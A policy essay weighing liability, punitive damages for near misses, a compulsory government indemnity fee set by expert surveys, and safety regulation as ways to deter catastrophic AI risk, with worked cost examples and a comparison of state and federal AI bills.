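The best warning of a catastrophe might be a plot that the police stop in time. But a foiled plot injures nobody, so nobody could sue the developer for damages. A statute could instead let the government collect a penalty if it learned of the plot and the model's part in it. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of AI laws from the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft federal Great American AI Act defines a "critical safety incident" without requiring actual harm, unlike the laws of California and New York. A reporting duty with that definition could reveal more foiled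 plots.

Weil (2024) acknowledges in *The limits of liability* that his mechanism would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warnings. He told AXRP that he still expects some connection between small and large failures, because even if one system gives no warning, a slightly different one might. Such a connection seems more likely for faults in a model's behavior than for a pandemic, which also requires an attacker with laboratory skills. For risks without warnings, Weil would consider requiring government approval, as for new drugs.

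### Estimating the risk in court

To set the award, a jury would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe had been. The developer in the safeguard example would owe $170 million for a near miss if the jury put the yearly risk at 0.001%, and $170 billion if it put the risk at 1%.

Weil expects each side to call its own experts, as in other cases, and points out that juries already put a price on pain and suffering. The jury would decide what risk the developer should have seen when it trained and released this particular model, not how dangerous AI is in general. Investigators could test the model again after the incident to see whether it would have given a more skilled attacker the help needed for something worse. Weil told AXRP that juries' estimates can be very rough as long as they are not consistently too high or too low.

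That is true of the average award, but deterrence also depends on whether the safeguard lowers the award. If juries responded mainly to how frightening an incident was, a developer with the safeguard might pay as much per incident as one without it. The safeguard would then be worth buying only if it also made near misses less common.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a fixed formula that would raise damages for each item an incident met on a checklist of dangerous features, which would give juries less discretion. Weil considers the formula arbitrary and doubts that the items have yes-or-no answers, but he would welcome a better formula that a legislature could write into law. For misuse, such a formula might raise damages for each step toward a weapon that the model had helped with.

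*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) objects that courts' estimates would vary too much for developers to learn from them what to fix, and that developers might find lawyers a safer investment than precautions. Suppose $100 million of legal work would cut the chance of losing a $17 billion case by 10 percentage points. That would save $1.7 billion on average, or $17 per dollar spent, compared with $2.50 per dollar spent on the safeguard. The developer could profitably buy both. But if its lawyers cut its chance of losing below 40%, and courts did not raise awards to compensate, the safeguard would no longer be worth buying.

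### Constitutional limits on punitive awards

American courts generally award punitive damages only against defendants who acted maliciously or recklessly. A developer that ignored its engineers' warnings about a filter might meet that standard, but one that followed ordinary industry practice probably would not.

The Supreme Court also limits the size of punitive awards under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said few awards significantly above nine times the victim's compensation would be acceptable. By that measure, $17 billion in punitive damages would require a near miss that did about $1.9 billion of harm, which the Future of Life Institute would already call a catastrophe.

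The court has sometimes allowed a higher ratio. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld punitive damages 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it explained that only potential harm to the person suing counts, and that a jury may not punish a company for injuring other people. Almost no one a pandemic might have killed would be a party to a lawsuit over the near miss, so this rule may be a bigger obstacle than the limit on the ratio.

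Weil does not expect courts to change the law on their own, noting that they have not adopted an older proposal by Shavell and the economist Mitchell Polinsky to raise punitive damages when defendants often escape liability. He told AXRP that a state legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, and that a statute would give developers the fair warning that due process requires. That warning would resolve the complaint that companies could not have anticipated such awards, but not necessarily the objection about people who are not parties to the lawsuit. A civil penalty paid to the state might avoid that objection, though it would have to satisfy the Constitution's ban on excessive fines.

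### Preventing only the small incidents

Developers could also reduce their near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a simple filter costs $100 million a year. It stops clumsy attackers, who cause half of the near misses, but not skilled ones, who could cause a catastrophe. If courts kept charging $17 billion per near miss, the filter would cut the developer's charges by $4.25 billion a year, but expected harm from catastrophes would stay at $10 billion.

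Weil worries about this failure. His formula would therefore base punitive damages on how much the measures needed to prevent the near miss would also have reduced the larger risk. Damages would be small for an incident that a simple filter would have stopped, and large for one in which a skilled attacker got everything needed from the model but then made a mistake in the laboratory. The formula would remove much of the reward for the simple filter, but it would also leave fewer near misses to charge for, so each charge would have to be larger.

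A developer could keep incidents quiet by settling with victims. The deterrent would remain, because a victim who could win $17 billion in court would demand a large part of it to settle. But a confidential settlement would hide the weakness behind the incident from regulators and other developers.

### A compulsory government indemnity

Trout would charge developers for the risk before any incident occurs. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government indemnify developers by covering what they owe after a disaster. In return, every developer that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power would have to pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts, surveyed regularly, would estimate how likely those disasters are.

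If the fee equals expected harm and each model is in use for a year, buying the safeguard would cut the developer's fee from $10 billion to $5 billion, just as it would cut the premium for full insurance. For comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $67 billion a year.

The fee would work even if the government could never pay for the disaster. Trout acknowledges in a footnote that a threat to humanity's existence would leave governments judgment-proof too. But the developer would already have paid by then, so the fee acts as a Pigouvian tax, which equals the expected harm an activity does to others. The fee would not depend on victims proving that the model caused the attack or that the developer was careless, so a developer with a 30% chance of losing in court would pay the same fee as one certain to lose.

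The survey would include the developers, because they know the most about their own models. To encourage honest answers, it would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it. Answers score higher if they are more common than the group predicted.

Suppose the survey asks whether a model's yearly risk of catastrophe is above 0.05%. Experts predict on average that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. The score for an answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

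- Yes: ln(40 ÷ 25) = 0.47
- No: ln(60 ÷ 75) = −0.22

The experts who said yes therefore earn more. This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will usually expect more yes answers than the rest of the group does, and so will expect yes to be surprisingly common. Answering truthfully is then the best strategy, as long as the expert expects most of the others to do the same.

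Developers would still have a reason to understate their own risk. If the fee depended on the average of 100 answers, a developer that answered zero instead of 0.1% would lower its fee by $100 million. Trout suggests offering much larger rewards for good answers, or ignoring a developer's answer when setting that developer's fee. Most respondents would be independent experts, and the government would fine developers that agreed on their answers in advance.

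A survey could also protect secrets better than an inspection. A developer that knew of a serious weakness in its filter could report a higher estimate of the risk without describing the weakness to anyone who might exploit it.

The fee's design needs more work before it would reward the safeguard. Trout criticizes the government's old fees for indemnifying nuclear plants because they were based on a plant's maximum power output, which gave owners no credit for running it carefully. But Trout recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, and the paper's sample survey question specifies only how much computing power was used to train a model. The survey would also have to cover each developer's safeguards, and a yearly survey might miss a filter that the developer added after training.

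Because the government would have taken over the developer's liability, a fee that did not vary with the developer's safeguards could make it less careful than it is now. Insurance at a flat premium could have the same effect.

Trout would use the money to support safety research, which developers underfund because their competitors benefit from it too. The government would add to developers' contributions under a formula called quadratic financing. To set a project's total funding, the formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the result. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing. The formula favors research that many developers want, and it could help with underfunding, which Weil accepts liability cannot solve.

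### When experts disagree

The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards honesty, but honest experts can still be wrong, and nobody can check their estimates against a record of past catastrophes. If half of them put the yearly risk at 0.01% and half at 1%, the ordinary average is 0.505%, and the fee would be $50.5 billion. The geometric average, which reduces the influence of very high estimates, is 0.1%, and the fee would be $10 billion. The choice of averaging method would therefore change the fee about fivefold.

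The fee can encourage care even if experts disagree about the exact risk. If they agree that the safeguard halves the risk, using it halves the developer's fee. The saving covers the safeguard's cost as long as the fee without it is at least $4 billion. That requires a risk estimate of at least 0.04%, which is less than half the true figure.

Overestimating the risk would keep some beneficial models from being released. At an estimated risk of 1%, the developer would owe $50 billion a year even with the safeguard. It would withhold any model that earned less than $52 billion, even though society would gain from releasing any that earned more than $7 billion. An estimate that is too low would encourage too many releases.

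Weil objects that anyone able to measure a model's risk well enough to tax it could simply decide whether to allow its release. But as Shavell explains, the government needs to know only the expected harm to set a tax. To decide which precautions or activities to allow, it also needs to know their costs and benefits. Trout says that the survey method and the research funding formula both need more testing, and proposes that the program expire or shrink as developers become able to carry more of the risk themselves.

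### Safety rules when injurers cannot pay

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with a rule that requires the same care from everyone. In the model, each party knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only the range of possibilities. The best single standard suits an average party, so it demands too much of safer parties and too little of more dangerous ones. Liability lets all parties act on what they know, but they take too little care if they cannot pay in full or might escape a lawsuit. Shavell proved that regulation is better if the parties have few enough assets, are unlikely enough to be sued, or are similar enough to one another.

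Suppose a catastrophe involving one developer's model would do $10 trillion of harm, while one involving a second developer's less capable model would do $1 trillion. A safeguard would cost each developer $2 billion a year and cut its yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. Each year it would prevent $5 billion of expected harm from the first model but only $0.5 billion from the second, so only the first developer should buy it.

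| Policy | First developer buys? | Second developer buys? | Society's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, each developer has $1.5 trillion | No | No | $0 |
| Strict liability, each developer has more than $4 trillion | Yes | No | $3 billion |
| Rule for both developers | Yes | Yes | $1.5 billion |
| Rule for the first developer only | Yes | No | $3 billion |

If each developer has $1.5 trillion, society is better off under a crude rule than under liability. But if there were three developers like the second, the rule would waste more than it gained. A regulator that could identify the dangerous model, for example by testing models before release, would do as well as liability does when developers are very rich.

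*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) also considers administrative costs. Lawsuits cost nothing until someone is harmed, while a regulator has to be paid every year. The expense of a regulator should be easy to justify when there are only a few large developers to oversee and the gain is $3 billion a year.

The main objection is that regulators know less than companies. Weil told AXRP that Congress does not know better than the leading developers how to build safe systems, and he wants liability to make the companies work out how. A fixed list of precautions might miss the most useful one or require something worthless. Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that safety regulation and the Price-Anderson Act together almost entirely stifled nuclear power.

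But a developer's knowledge helps only if the developer has a reason to use it. A company with $1.5 trillion would lose the same amount in a $2 trillion catastrophe as in a $10 trillion one, so it gains nothing by working out which its AI could cause. The government may also know things that companies do not, such as which terrorist groups are trying to obtain pathogens. Shavell extended the model to cover such cases and found that regulation can correct for companies that underestimate a danger.

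Regulation and liability can also work together. Shavell found that, unless liability is very weak, the best policy combines it with a minimum standard that is lower than would be best with regulation alone. Richer or more dangerous companies then do more than the minimum because they fear lawsuits. Regulation can also make those lawsuits easier to win, since American courts may treat breaking a safety regulation as negligence in itself.

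### Fines in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but neither law requires the safeguards themselves. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Suppose a developer promised the safeguard in its published plan and then dropped it to save $2 billion a year. A single $1 million fine would equal 0.05% of one year's saving. Even if a court counted every day as a separate violation, fines for a year without the safeguard would total $365 million in California and about $1.1 billion in New York. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue for developers of general-purpose models. Anthropic's maximum fine would be about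 $2 billion at its third-quarter revenue rate.

A fine also has to account for undetected violations. If regulators notice a missing safeguard only half the time, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion. The developer with $1.5 trillion could pay that, so these fines are too small because legislatures set them low, not because the developer is judgment-proof.

The state laws may do more through disclosure than through fines, because employees, customers and future plaintiffs can hold a developer to its published plan. Schwarcz and Wolff would also require audits and tests.

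### What the federal bills would add

The federal proposals of late 2026 would threaten a developer's revenue as well as its cash. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by early December.

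| Proposal | Who tests models | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Models must meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary can block them |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | A developer needs approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organizations | The government can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards |

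Suppose a model would earn $20 billion a year, but a regulator refuses to approve it until it has the safeguard. The developer loses $2 billion in a little over five weeks, so it would do better to buy the safeguard at once. This pressure does not depend on the developer's assets, its chance of losing in court or the size of the catastrophe, but it does depend on the accuracy of the regulator's tests. A test could miss a dangerous ability and let the model through, or flag ordinary biology as weapons research and keep a useful model from the public.

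Approval before release is especially useful for models with openly published weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterward. It would do less about models from abroad. An American regulator could keep foreign companies from selling their models in the United States, but it could not easily stop an attacker from downloading one. Weil also warns that strict rules in one country, including strict liability, could push development into others.

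It also matters which models a law covers. According to Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A smaller model built specifically for biology could fall below that threshold and still help someone design a pathogen. The July text, which the office also published, covered misuse by counting help with making or releasing biological weapons as a catastrophic risk if more than 50 people could die or suffer serious injury in a single incident.

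Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill comes closest to the approval system that Weil would fall back on. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. The White House has separately given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

The SAFE AI Act would go further. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which could reveal dangerous abilities while few people had access. The Act would also let the government limit how quickly a developer's models gained new abilities, which could reduce the pressure to race because the limit would apply to every developer. The Act's weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders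 to halt a model almost immediately. In the safeguard example, a developer without the safeguard would create $15 billion of expected harm in those 18 months, half of which the safeguard would have prevented.
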